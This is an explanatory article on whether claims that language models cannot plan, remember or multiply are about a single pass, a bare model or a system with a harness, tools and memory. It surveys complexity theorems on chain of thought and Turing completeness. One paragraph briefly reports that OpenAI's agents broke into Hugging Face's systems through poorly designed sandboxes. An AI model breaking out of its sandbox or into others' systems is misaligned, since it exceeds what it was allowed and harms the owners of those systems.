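# Model or system: what claims about the limits of language models refer to

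## What is being judged: a single pass, a model or a whole system

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code run on LLMs. Critics have made limit claims about them, statements that some class of AI cannot do some kind of task, such as the claims that language models cannot plan, cannot remember and cannot act on their own. What such a claim means depends on its unit, the thing it is about. The phrase "language model" leaves the unit unclear, because people use it both for a network that computes one token and for a finished product that searches the web, runs code and keeps notes from one day to the next.

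### From one pass to a running model

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The network consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once people start using the model. In a single pass, the network runs once over all the tokens in its input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an ordinary program then picks one.

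To produce a sentence, that program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, repeating this until the text ends. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, describes this sampling loop in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. Such models are called "autoregressive" because each output becomes part of the next input. A bare model is a network with fixed weights and this loop, without tools or external storage. Its context is the text it can draw on at a given moment, up to a maximum length.

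Because a model's output becomes part of its input, the model can use it as scratch paper. Many models now write intermediate text, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace adds more passes without adding a new part to the bare model, and each later pass can use the text that earlier passes produced.

### What a harness adds

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published the glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) after finding that researchers at a 2026 conference could not agree on these terms. According to the glossary, a model on its own "has no memory between calls, and no loop". Here, the loop is the one in which an agent acts, looks at the result and acts again, not the sampling loop. A harness is the program around the model that supplies both the memory and the loop. It builds the model's input,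 runs its tools, stores its state and decides when to stop. Hugging Face prefers to reserve "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that executes, but many people use either word for everything that is not the model. A model together with its harness, tools, memory stores and verifiers is a scaffolded system, which most people would call an agent.

Even a plain chatbot has a thin harness, which mainly constructs the prompt. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks which country is south of Rwanda. Before the question reaches the network, the harness adds a passage, invisible to the user, that introduces a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent and gives a few sample questions with answers. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" becomes a likely continuation only once this passage has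 been added.

To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as to run code, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context. Memory is also text that the harness manages. Short-term memory is the text in the context during one run, while long-term memory is kept in outside storage until the harness retrieves it. When the record of a run gets too long for the context, the harness may replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. A verifier checks whether a proposed answer is correct, for instance by running a program's tests. Some experiments use an oracle verifier, which consults the answer key or hidden tests and would not exist in real use. The stopping rule ends the run when an answer passes the check or the budget runs out.

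### One multiplication, from the single pass upward

Take 47,382,916 × 80,514,637. The product is 3,815,018,281,741,492.

Suppose a model is multiplying two long numbers, must write the answer without showing any working, and has reached the eighth digit from the right. In long multiplication, that column adds up eight products of single digits, plus a carry that depends on every column further right. The model writes from left to right, so it hasn't written any of those columns yet and must do all of this work inside the network in a single pass. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined why transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, fail at multi-digit multiplication after ordinary training. It analyzed the inner workings of a model that had learned the task through implicit chain of thought, in which training gradually removes the written steps until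 the network does them internally. That model had learned to connect the distant digits correctly. The failure therefore came from the usual training recipe, at least for the numbers studied, and not from a limit on what a transformer can represent.

With a reasoning trace, the bare model can use the school method of writing out eight partial products and adding them. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out that each step of this method involves only two digits and a carry. It also says that standard transformers are almost entirely unable to multiply numbers longer than those they trained on, and that adding parameters does not help. The difficulty of the task therefore depends a good deal on whether the model can write down the intermediate steps. Even when it can, one wrong carry makes the result wrong.

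If the model has a general-purpose tool such as a code interpreter, it can write one line of Python, which the harness runs, returning sixteen correct digits to the context for the model to copy. The model recognizes the multiplication and transcribes the numbers, while Python does the calculation. Nobody designed the harness for this particular calculation, so it would work equally well for a tax return or a broken website.

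An engineer who knows that the test consists of eight-digit multiplications could write a task-specific harness that splits both numbers into digits, calls the model separately for each of the 64 one-digit products, and adds them up in ordinary code. The harness could also include a verifier that compares remainders on division by nine. The digits of the two factors sum to 40 and 34, which leave remainders of 4 and 7. Multiplying those remainders gives 28, which leaves 1, and the digits of the product sum to 64, which also leaves 1. This check catches most single-digit errors but misses two swapped digits. The whole system would score very well even if the model could only multiply one-digit numbers.

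So "language models cannot multiply eight-digit numbers" can be true of a single pass and false of the same network with an interpreter.

### Shanahan's distinction

Shanahan made a similar distinction to clarify when words like "know" and "believe" apply. He separated the "bare-bones" LLM, which is the architecture and its trained parameters, from the system that contains it. The bare-bones LLM is slightly narrower than the bare model defined above because it excludes the sampling loop. It is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution and does nothing by itself.

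Shanahan argues that such a function does not really know that Burundi is south of Rwanda. At most it "knows" that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow certain other words, and confusing the two is a category mistake. Being able to continue "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" is likewise not knowledge of a fact. For Shanahan, it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole dialogue system knows something, but the answer for a simple chatbot is still no, because it cannot check its words against anything.

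Many readers took this to mean that an LLM is just a next-token predictor and that nothing made from one could have beliefs, a reading Shanahan (2024) rejects in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. The paper considers a series of systems, from the bare function to the chatbot, then systems that take in images, fetch web pages or run code, and finally robots. It argues that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step. For example, a robot asked whether a nearby pot is full might be able to go and look, which a chatbot cannot do.

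Moving from the model to a larger system does not settle every case. In SayCan, a robot system discussed in Shanahan's 2022 paper, a language model scores possible actions for usefulness, while a separate perception module estimates which of them are feasible in the room. When the robot fetches a sponge, the language model has not itself detected that a sponge was there. Shanahan also treats reasoning as harder to judge than belief. A valid inference about "squirgles" that are "splonky" stays valid whatever the words mean, so lack of contact with the world does not count against it. Shanahan's distinction between model and system applies to all claims about limits, but the verdict on belief does not extend to multiplication, or to a planning puzzle whose rules are all in the prompt.

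### Three limit claims and the units they name

The best-known claim about planning comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". The words "by themselves" limit the claim to the LLM alone. The group is optimistic about the scaffolded system described in the second half of the title, in which the LLM proposes plans and outside critics test them, but it does not credit the LLM with any planning when that system succeeds.

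In the 2024 podcast, LeCun said that LLMs "don't really have persistent memory" and that "they certainly can't plan". He was judging the autoregressive LLM. Read that way, his statement about memory is nearly true by definition, because a network with fixed weights keeps nothing that is not in its context. Fridman asked whether one could build long-term memory and reasoning on top of such a model. LeCun replied that this would become clear in the near future, and predicted that systems able to plan their answers would have a very different blueprint.

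Both men rely on the observation that the network does a constant amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Strictly, this is an argument about a single pass. LeCun himself notes that total computation grows with the number of tokens in the answer, and a model that writes a long trace for a hard problem does more computation on it. Kambhampati's group anticipates this reply in a footnote, arguing that worked steps change the original prompt or training. It also found that prompting for such steps did little for planning in the models of the day. But deciding whether a trace counts as part of the model "by itself" already means choosing what is being judged.

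LeCun has since been more explicit about what he counts as a pure LLM. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that "There's no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which generate many candidates and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". The success of such a system therefore cannot refute his claim, but the claim also covers less and less of what people use.

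Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who has long criticized reliance on LLMs, wrote in an early 2025 newsletter post on AI agents that "you can't build reliable agents unless you can solve the hallucination problem". Hallucination is the tendency of models to produce confident-sounding false statements. His claim is about the agent as a whole system, though one built on generative AI. He expected useful agents eventually, but probably not this decade "except in narrow use cases". LeCun also refers to systems when he discusses acting. He said in a lecture at Brown University that almost no agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun grants that LLMs work well in two domains where reasoning is done by manipulating symbols, but says that for everyday planning "they're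 just never going to get there".

Marcus's claims are sometimes about pure LLMs and sometimes about whole systems. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he praises Claude Code and insists that it is "NOT a pure LLM", citing leaked source code with a large block of hand-written conditional rules. That distinction protects a claim about pure LLMs but not his 2025 forecast, which covered any agents people might use, however they were built. His only defense of that forecast is its exception for narrow uses.

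### Two faulty inferences

One mistake is to assume that a system has the same limits as the network inside it. The network keeps nothing between calls, but an assistant can recall last week's conversation if the harness saves and retrieves it. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that a model that miscounts the letter r in a word can still write the line of Python that counts it. He adds that a better model could count unaided, but at roughly a million times the cost.

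A limit of one part also limits the whole system when no other part makes up for it. In Kambhampati and colleagues' proposed design, the critics guarantee that any plan they let through is correct, but the LLM has to generate the candidates. If it never proposes a good plan, the critics have nothing to approve. Marcus's argument about agents likewise holds only if nothing else in the agent compensates for the model's errors, but his own account of Claude Code describes something that does.

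The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model can multiply because a system containing it multiplied correctly. Kambhampati and colleagues find this mistake in published claims that LLMs plan or check their own work. In some of those studies a simulator did the checking, and in others a person kept prompting the model until the plan was correct, which makes the person part of the system. A system's success does show something narrower about the model. The success of Brooker's system, for example, shows that the model can write a correct line of Python.

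Crediting the harness is no safer than crediting the model. Marcus concludes from the leaked code that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic parts, not because of scaling. The code shows that those parts exist, but not how much they contribute. Hugging Face observes that two products with the same model can feel completely different, and that putting a better model in the same harness also changes the experience. To measure how much the model and the harness each contribute, someone has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

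Arguments about danger also depend on what is being judged. LeCun has argued, as The Decoder reports, that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. If that premise is about the model alone, it does not by itself apply to the agents that companies run. LeCun separately claims that agents act without foreseeing the results, but he concludes from this that acting in that way "might be dangerous". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, he blamed oversight and design. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what they were asked to do, but that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

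## Theorems about one pass and about reasoning in text

Kambhampati's group and LeCun both point to the fixed amount of computation that a network does for each token. Theoretical computer scientists have made that observation precise. Their theorems are more about how many of the network's operations must run in sequence, each using the result of the one before, than about the total amount of computation, which is large.

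### Why one pass is shallow

A transformer is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each position in the text, a layer gathers information from earlier positions through an operation called attention, then does some arithmetic on it. The layer processes all positions at once, using only the output of the layer below. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward to later positions, but never back down. Once the top layer has computed a result, no layer remains to process it further in that pass.

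Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how long this chain of dependent operations can get. They split the network into operations that each take at most two numbers, then counted the operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding a thousand numbers contributes only ten operations to such a path, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. In Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the longest path has at most 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Longer inputs hardly change these limits. Doubling the input adds 20 operations in the larger model.

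Present models are not much deeper. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that no open-weight reasoning model exceeds 17,000 on a similar measure, and that the figure has grown slowly over recent years. OpenAI keeps its architectures secret, but the paper quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

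The bound would not apply to some other designs. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so its chain grows with the length of the text. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its internal numbers back into its first layer without turning them into words. As stated, the theorems below do not cover such models.

### What TC0 contains

Complexity theorists use circuits to study shallow, wide computation. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple yes-or-no function of its inputs. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and a gate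 may have any number of inputs.

TC0 contains many useful problems, including the multiplication and division of long numbers. Being limited to TC0 therefore cannot be what makes models fail at multiplying in one pass. This agrees with the earlier finding that the usual training recipe caused the failure.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the network's numerical precision grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, which is just enough to identify any position in the text. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation had relied on infinite precision. Real models use a fixed precision, such as 16 bits, which is even more restrictive than logarithmic precision for very long inputs.

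Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem concerns exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve small instances of a hard problem. They also note that the theorem does not cover a model that reads its own previous output, so it applies only to a single pass.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 5, and finally 2 and 3. The order changes as follows:

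- After 1 and 2: B A C D E
- After 2 and 5: B E C D A
- After 3 and 4: B E D C A
- After 1 and 5: A E D C B
- After 2 and 3: A D E C B

Going through the list this way takes as many rounds as there are swaps. Enough helpers working at the same time can finish faster by combining each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps shrinks to 512 rearrangements after one round, 256 after two, and a single one after ten. But each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network with a fixed number of layers will run out of layers once the list is long enough.

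Even a cleverer method probably couldn't manage with a fixed number of rounds. In 1986 David Barrington proved that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as nearly all complexity theorists believe, no fixed number of layers is enough for every list. This argument works only with five or more cups.

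The argument is about arbitrarily long lists, though, and the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If a network needed two layers for each round of combining, 60 layers would be enough for about a billion swaps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives an explicit construction of this kind, with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the longest input. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a real model loses track after a few dozen swaps.

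The model can avoid this obstacle by writing down intermediate results. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a vocabulary can give each order its own token. After each swap, the model writes the token for the current order. On the next pass, it only has to find that token and the next swap and look up the result, which is the same small task each time. A thousand swaps therefore take a thousand tokens but no more layers than ten swaps.

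In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem, with arbitrary rearrangements in place of swaps. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Models that wrote out the intermediate orders solved the task, even with few layers. To test whether the extra information in training explained this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate orders without being able to read them back. These models did not solve the task well, so the improvement came from being able to use a written result in the next step.

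### How much a trace adds

A year earlier, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had studied two tasks: evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. To keep every number to one token, they used arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock does at twelve. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth cannot give the answers directly at every length unless its width grows faster than any power of the input's length. But a five-layer transformer can write out a correct step-by-step solution for an expression of any length, and four layers are enough for the equations. Feng and colleagues explain this through "effective depth". Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so the number of operations it can perform in sequence, each depending on the last, grows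 with the length of the solution.

Li and colleagues showed more generally that a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, because each token can record the output of one gate and later passes can look up those outputs. Their construction stores the circuit's wiring in the network's encoding of positions, so it needs a different transformer for each input length. The construction also accounts for an older experimental result, in which a model that printed a row of dots instead of its working did no better than one that answered directly, because the dots took up just as many passes but carried no intermediate results.

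How far a trace extends a model's reach depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of n tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little more, and only problems that need a tiny working memory |
| Proportional to n | Every task that means tracking a fixed set of states, such as the cups |
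| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Theorists often use it as a stand-in for what is feasible. A transformer can solve every problem in P because it can imitate a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, by generating one token per step. An ordinary computer can also run the transformer in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve any problem outside P.

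For the first half, Merrill and Sabharwal needed an idealized form of attention and small changes to the usual architecture. Brösamle and Eckstein used the softmax attention of real models and rounded numbers, but they let the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the computation's length. By their estimate, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of around 10^38 tokens. So the idealizations do not seem to hide any practical obstacle, at least to the existence of suitable weights.

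### Which results rest on conjectures

Theorists have proved, under the stated assumptions, that a single pass stays within TC0 and that polynomial traces match P. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026), a survey, lists their equality as an open question. If the classes were equal, the cup problem would be in TC0, and the argument that one pass can't solve it would fail. The impossibility results of Feng and colleagues depend on the same kind of conjecture. Few theorists worry about this, but a skeptic who says there is a mathematical proof that transformers can't follow a long list of swaps is overstating what has been shown.

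Some limits can be proved without relying on an unproven conjecture. Li and colleagues showed that if precision is fixed and the network rounds after every addition, a transformer without a reasoning trace falls into AC0, a circuit class without majority gates. Circuits in AC0 provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

Chen, Peng and Wu proved another unconditional limit, one that relies on no unproven conjectures, in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024). Their task is a chain of look-ups in which each result determines where to look next. A network with L layers fails on a chain of L look-ups if the number of attention heads times their dimension times the bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. This exponent is tiny for any real L, so the prompt must be extremely long compared with the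 network's width, and no model will ever meet the condition. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model with 28 layers, the number of tokens in the prompt would have more than 10^34 digits.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All the positive results so far show that some setting of the weights solves the task. Training has to find such a setting from a limited number of examples, and in practice these are shorter than some of the problems the model will later be given. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked what a transformer can learn from short traces and apply to much longer ones.

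Their answer removes much of the trace's advantage. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, any task with a trace that generalizes reliably lies in TC0. The proof assumes an idealized learner that picks the simplest network that fits all examples up to some length. For a task outside TC0, the theory predicts that a learner trained on problems up to a given length will fail at some greater length, however large the training length gets. The cups task is outside TC0 if the usual conjecture holds. Weights exist that can follow any list by writing a trace, but we should not expect training on short lists to produce them.

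The hard part is finding the right information in the text. To make the 700th swap, the model has to pick out the 700th item of the list, and only its position distinguishes it from hundreds of identical ones. In other tasks, the model has to find the latest value of something that has changed many times. Models tend to fail at both on texts longer than those they were trained on.

Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each. "Signpost" tokens give every item a unique label, which the trace can repeat. The trace also records each change from an old value to a new one, rather than only the new value, so the model can find the current value by counting changes instead of searching for the last one. With both remedies and a stock of labels that grows with the problem, they proved that a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine in a way that carries over to longer runs. In their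 experiments, transformers trained from scratch did not extend their traces to longer permutation problems, but did better with the new format. The format also helped when they prompted existing models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each list length, so their models' success does not contradict the theorem. Feng and colleagues found that their models could handle inputs somewhat longer than the training examples. This is also compatible with the theorem, which concerns extension to unlimited lengths rather than to slightly longer inputs.

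Brösamle and Eckstein also studied learnability. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a search that tries a digit, follows its consequences and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Models that wrote one continuous trace failed once the context got too long. Larger models did better at long contexts, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This is a reason not to read engineering advice into the theorems with logarithmic precision, which would have suggested raising the precision rather than the model's size.

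### Scores without a trace

Kurtulush measured how three open-weight models from 2024 perform without room to write out their reasoning. Most tests limited the models to 32 tokens, enough for an answer but not for any working. Kurtulush compared the results with those from ordinary step-by-step answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 39.9% when it answered directly and 93.8% when it wrote out its reasoning first. On the harder MATH problems, written reasoning raised its score from 31.9% to 87.3% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 4.7% to 63.3%. Scores fell as problems required more consecutive steps when the models answered directly, but stayed roughly level when they wrote out their reasoning. On two multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge, written reasoning added at most 4.6 points. On programming tasks,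 it raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen by 23.2 points but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter version by 28.7.

Kurtulush links these gaps to serial depth and classes the math tests as "P-complete", which means among the hardest problems in P. This is a stretch, because P-completeness describes a family of problems with no limit on length, and a word problem with at most eight steps is far from the point at which a network of 28 to 64 layers must fail. The larger Qwen also did much better than the smaller one without writing out its working, scoring 39.9% against 23.1% on GSM8K. The scores seem more likely to reflect what these networks have learned to do in one pass than what any network of their depth could do.

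All three models are small and two years old, so the figures don't indicate how well 2026 frontier models perform without writing first. But the figures do show that a test score can change completely depending on whether the model may write before it answers.

### What the theorems do for the skeptics

If the usual conjectures hold, the theorems solidly support the Kambhampati group's argument from constant computation per token for a single pass and problems of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 list of problems that a single pass cannot solve exactly includes planning.

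The argument no longer holds once the model can write. How much the trace helps depends on the kind of planning. One planning task is to choose the best actions when their outcomes are partly random and all possible situations are listed in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite it as a problem that shallow circuits probably can't solve, but it is in P, so a transformer with a long enough trace can solve it in principle. Checking a given plan by going through its actions one at a time is also in P, which matters for the claim that LLMs cannot verify their own work. General planning, in which even the shortest plan may be extremely long, is probably outside P. A trace of polynomial length would then not be enough for the model to solve it, but a conventional planning program limited to polynomial time couldn't solve it either.

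LeCun's statement that "There's no search in a pure LLM" holds for one pass in the sense that the network can't try something, detect that it failed and go back. But it doesn't hold for every reasoning trace, because Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku models wrote out this kind of search without a second network choosing among candidates.

None of this shows that a particular model plans well. The theorems assume that the network writes the right token at every step, but Llama 3.1 8B got about a quarter of the school word problems wrong even when it wrote out its working. The work of Kraus and colleagues supports the skeptics' claim that models learn procedures that break down on longer problems, and allowing a trace doesn't refute that claim. It doesn't refute LeCun's point about persistent memory either, since a trace lasts only as long as the context that holds it.

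## Theorems about a fixed model with memory and a control loop

A model that works through a long problem in writing eventually fills its context. The harness then has to delete old text, summarize it or move it into storage. Theorists have shown that this choice affects what a model with fixed weights can compute at all.

The standard of comparison in these theorems is the Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and an endless tape divided into cells. At each step, the machine is in one of a fixed number of states and reads the symbol in one cell. The rule for that state and symbol determines which symbol it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, Turing machines can carry out any procedure that any computer can. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate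 any other Turing machine whose description is on the tape. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function that a Turing machine can compute, the class has a single member that computes it for inputs of every length.

### One model or one for each length

Many proofs that transformers are Turing-complete don't meet the condition that a single model must handle inputs of every length. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) compares the assumptions behind these proofs. Most let the context window grow with the text, and many also let numerical precision grow. A real model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so these proofs effectively use a different transformer for each input length. Similarly, each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a longer input needs a new circuit.

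Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about traces and the complexity class P, like Li and colleagues' construction, shows how much a transformer needs to solve a problem of a given size. Neither result shows that one fixed model is Turing-complete.

### Why a fixed model loses count

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a single transformer that can attend to text of any length but rounds every number to a fixed number of decimal places. They proved that no such transformer can evaluate every arithmetic expression, no matter how long its reasoning trace is.

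When the network reads the sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, with enough terms, its attention weights all become zero. The network encodes the distance between two tokens as a set of angles. Rounded angles can take only finitely many values, so the codes start repeating after some number of positions. Attention takes an average in which each position's weight is its score divided by the total of all scores. When enough positions share the same score, the total exceeds the largest number the number format can hold, and every weight becomes zero. Scores too small for the format have already been rounded to zero.

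In either case, adding the right number of "+ 1" terms to a long enough sum doesn't change the numbers at the end of the input. The model therefore outputs the same first token for both sums, then the same second token, and so on through the trace to the answer, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

The proof requires extremely long sums. With three decimal places, it may need about six billion repetitions for each layer before failure is certain, while a large context window today holds about a million tokens. Models also get much shorter sums wrong, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

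Part of the problem remains even with unlimited precision. Attention averages over the whole text, so the influence of any one token shrinks as the text grows. Qiao and colleagues proved that changing one earlier token among n changes the network's output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. But changing a single digit in a sum changes the correct answer. A transformer that must prefer the right token by some fixed margin will therefore fail on long enough inputs. Without that margin, they proved only that training has zero probability of producing a transformer that always succeeds, if the number of different traces it may use is limited. Whether the result holds without such conditions is an open question.

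### What the harness keeps

Cui and colleagues held the model fixed and varied the way in which the harness manages its context:

| What the harness does | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a summary | At most what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| Feeds in the front of the text, appends one new token at the end and deletes the first | The same as a machine with memory proportional to the input |
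| Does the same, but can append two tokens at a time | Everything a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write external memory | Everything a Turing machine can |

When the harness only summarizes, everything the system retains about earlier text must fit in the window. The window has finitely many possible contents, so some texts that require different answers will end up with the same summary. Such a system can't always tell whether two strings are identical if the strings are long enough. The same reasoning applies to truncation, in which the harness permanently discards the oldest text.

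The appending method loses less because the model can copy what it reads to the end of the text before the harness deletes it. The whole text then serves as memory, but it never gets longer than the original input. Appending two tokens at a time removes that limit, as *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) had shown.

A fixed amount of memory can still be large. A window of a million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold about two megabytes of information. Every physical computer also has fixed memory, so strictly speaking a laptop belongs in the table's first row too. Cui and colleagues cite Claude Code's compaction command as an example of summarizing, but coding agents can also save files and reread them later, so the limit on systems that only summarize doesn't apply to them.

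### A language model as the processor

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory of named entries. He had it simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols without changing the model's weights.

At each step, the harness retrieves the instruction for the current state, inserts the symbol from the current cell and sends the text to the model. The model returns the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next instruction, and the harness stores these. Schuurmans limited the harness to simple pattern matching and counting to make sure it didn't provide the universality by itself.

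One of the 15 states ignores the symbol it reads, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans tried them all with randomness turned off, and the model answered every one correctly. Since every step of every computation uses one of these prompts, the system can run any program if it has enough memory and time. But the model's behavior was "brittle". Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to "if, then, else" instructions.

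Qiao and colleagues proved a general version for agents. Their agent has a decision module, which checks whether the imitated Turing machine has halted, and an execution module, which applies the rule for the current state and symbol. Both are transformers with finite precision. A memory module stores the tape, and simple tools pass text between the parts. Each cycle reproduces one step of the machine. The precision the transformers need depends on the machine's number of states, not on the length of the input, because the memory module stores everything else.

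The paper also compares the two designs, a single model and an agent, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. The single model could write out its reasoning in one reply. The agent called the model repeatedly, first to choose the next operation and then to calculate it, while tools only retrieved the numbers and stored the result. At 30 operators, the agent scored 23 percentage points higher than the single model with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions the agent sometimes did worse, since each extra call is a chance to make a mistake. The experiment shows that small steps and external notes reduce ordinary errors. It doesn't show that the impossibility theorem predicts those errors, because the expressions are far too short for the theorem to matter.

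### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about agents. Vishal Sikka is a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin is at Stanford University. Like Kambhampati's group and LeCun, they start from the fact that each pass performs a fixed amount of computation. Attention compares the input tokens with one another, so a pass over N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes roughly N²·d operations. A small Llama model they measured performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an equation.

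They infer from this that an LLM can't correctly carry out a task that needs more than N²·d operations. Their theorem is that, given a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent, will unavoidably hallucinate". For the proof, they cite the 1965 time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems can be solved in a longer time but not in a shorter one. They add that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks, because the checker has the same limit.

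But N²·d is the amount of computation for one token, as Sikka and Sikka acknowledge, and the total grows with every token that a model or an agent writes. One of their examples is to list every string of k tokens that can be made from a given set. With two tokens to choose from and k = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings. Writing them all takes about 21 million tokens, each needing one pass. The model may make a mistake or run out of context, but the amount of computation per pass doesn't limit the total. The time-hierarchy theorem does give a limit once the total number of tokens is fixed, as it does for any computer with a time limit.

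Matrix multiplication, another of their examples, fits within the budget of a single pass if the prompt contains the matrices. Two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million, while the ordinary method needs only a million multiplications. One pass still can't write out the product, but not because of the number of operations. Checking a product is also easier than computing it. To check that AB = C for n × n matrices, a checker can multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which takes on the order of n² steps and rarely misses an error.

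Their example of a task that is hard to check is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. To verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they say, an agent would have to compare it with about 10^17 others. But they reach this number by ruling out heuristics, precomputed bounds and other shortcuts. Under that rule, a conventional program that checked a billion routes per second would need about two years. If shortcuts are allowed, an exact method from 1962 finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. An agent with a code interpreter could run the same method. For much larger numbers of cities, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, for an LLM or any other computer.

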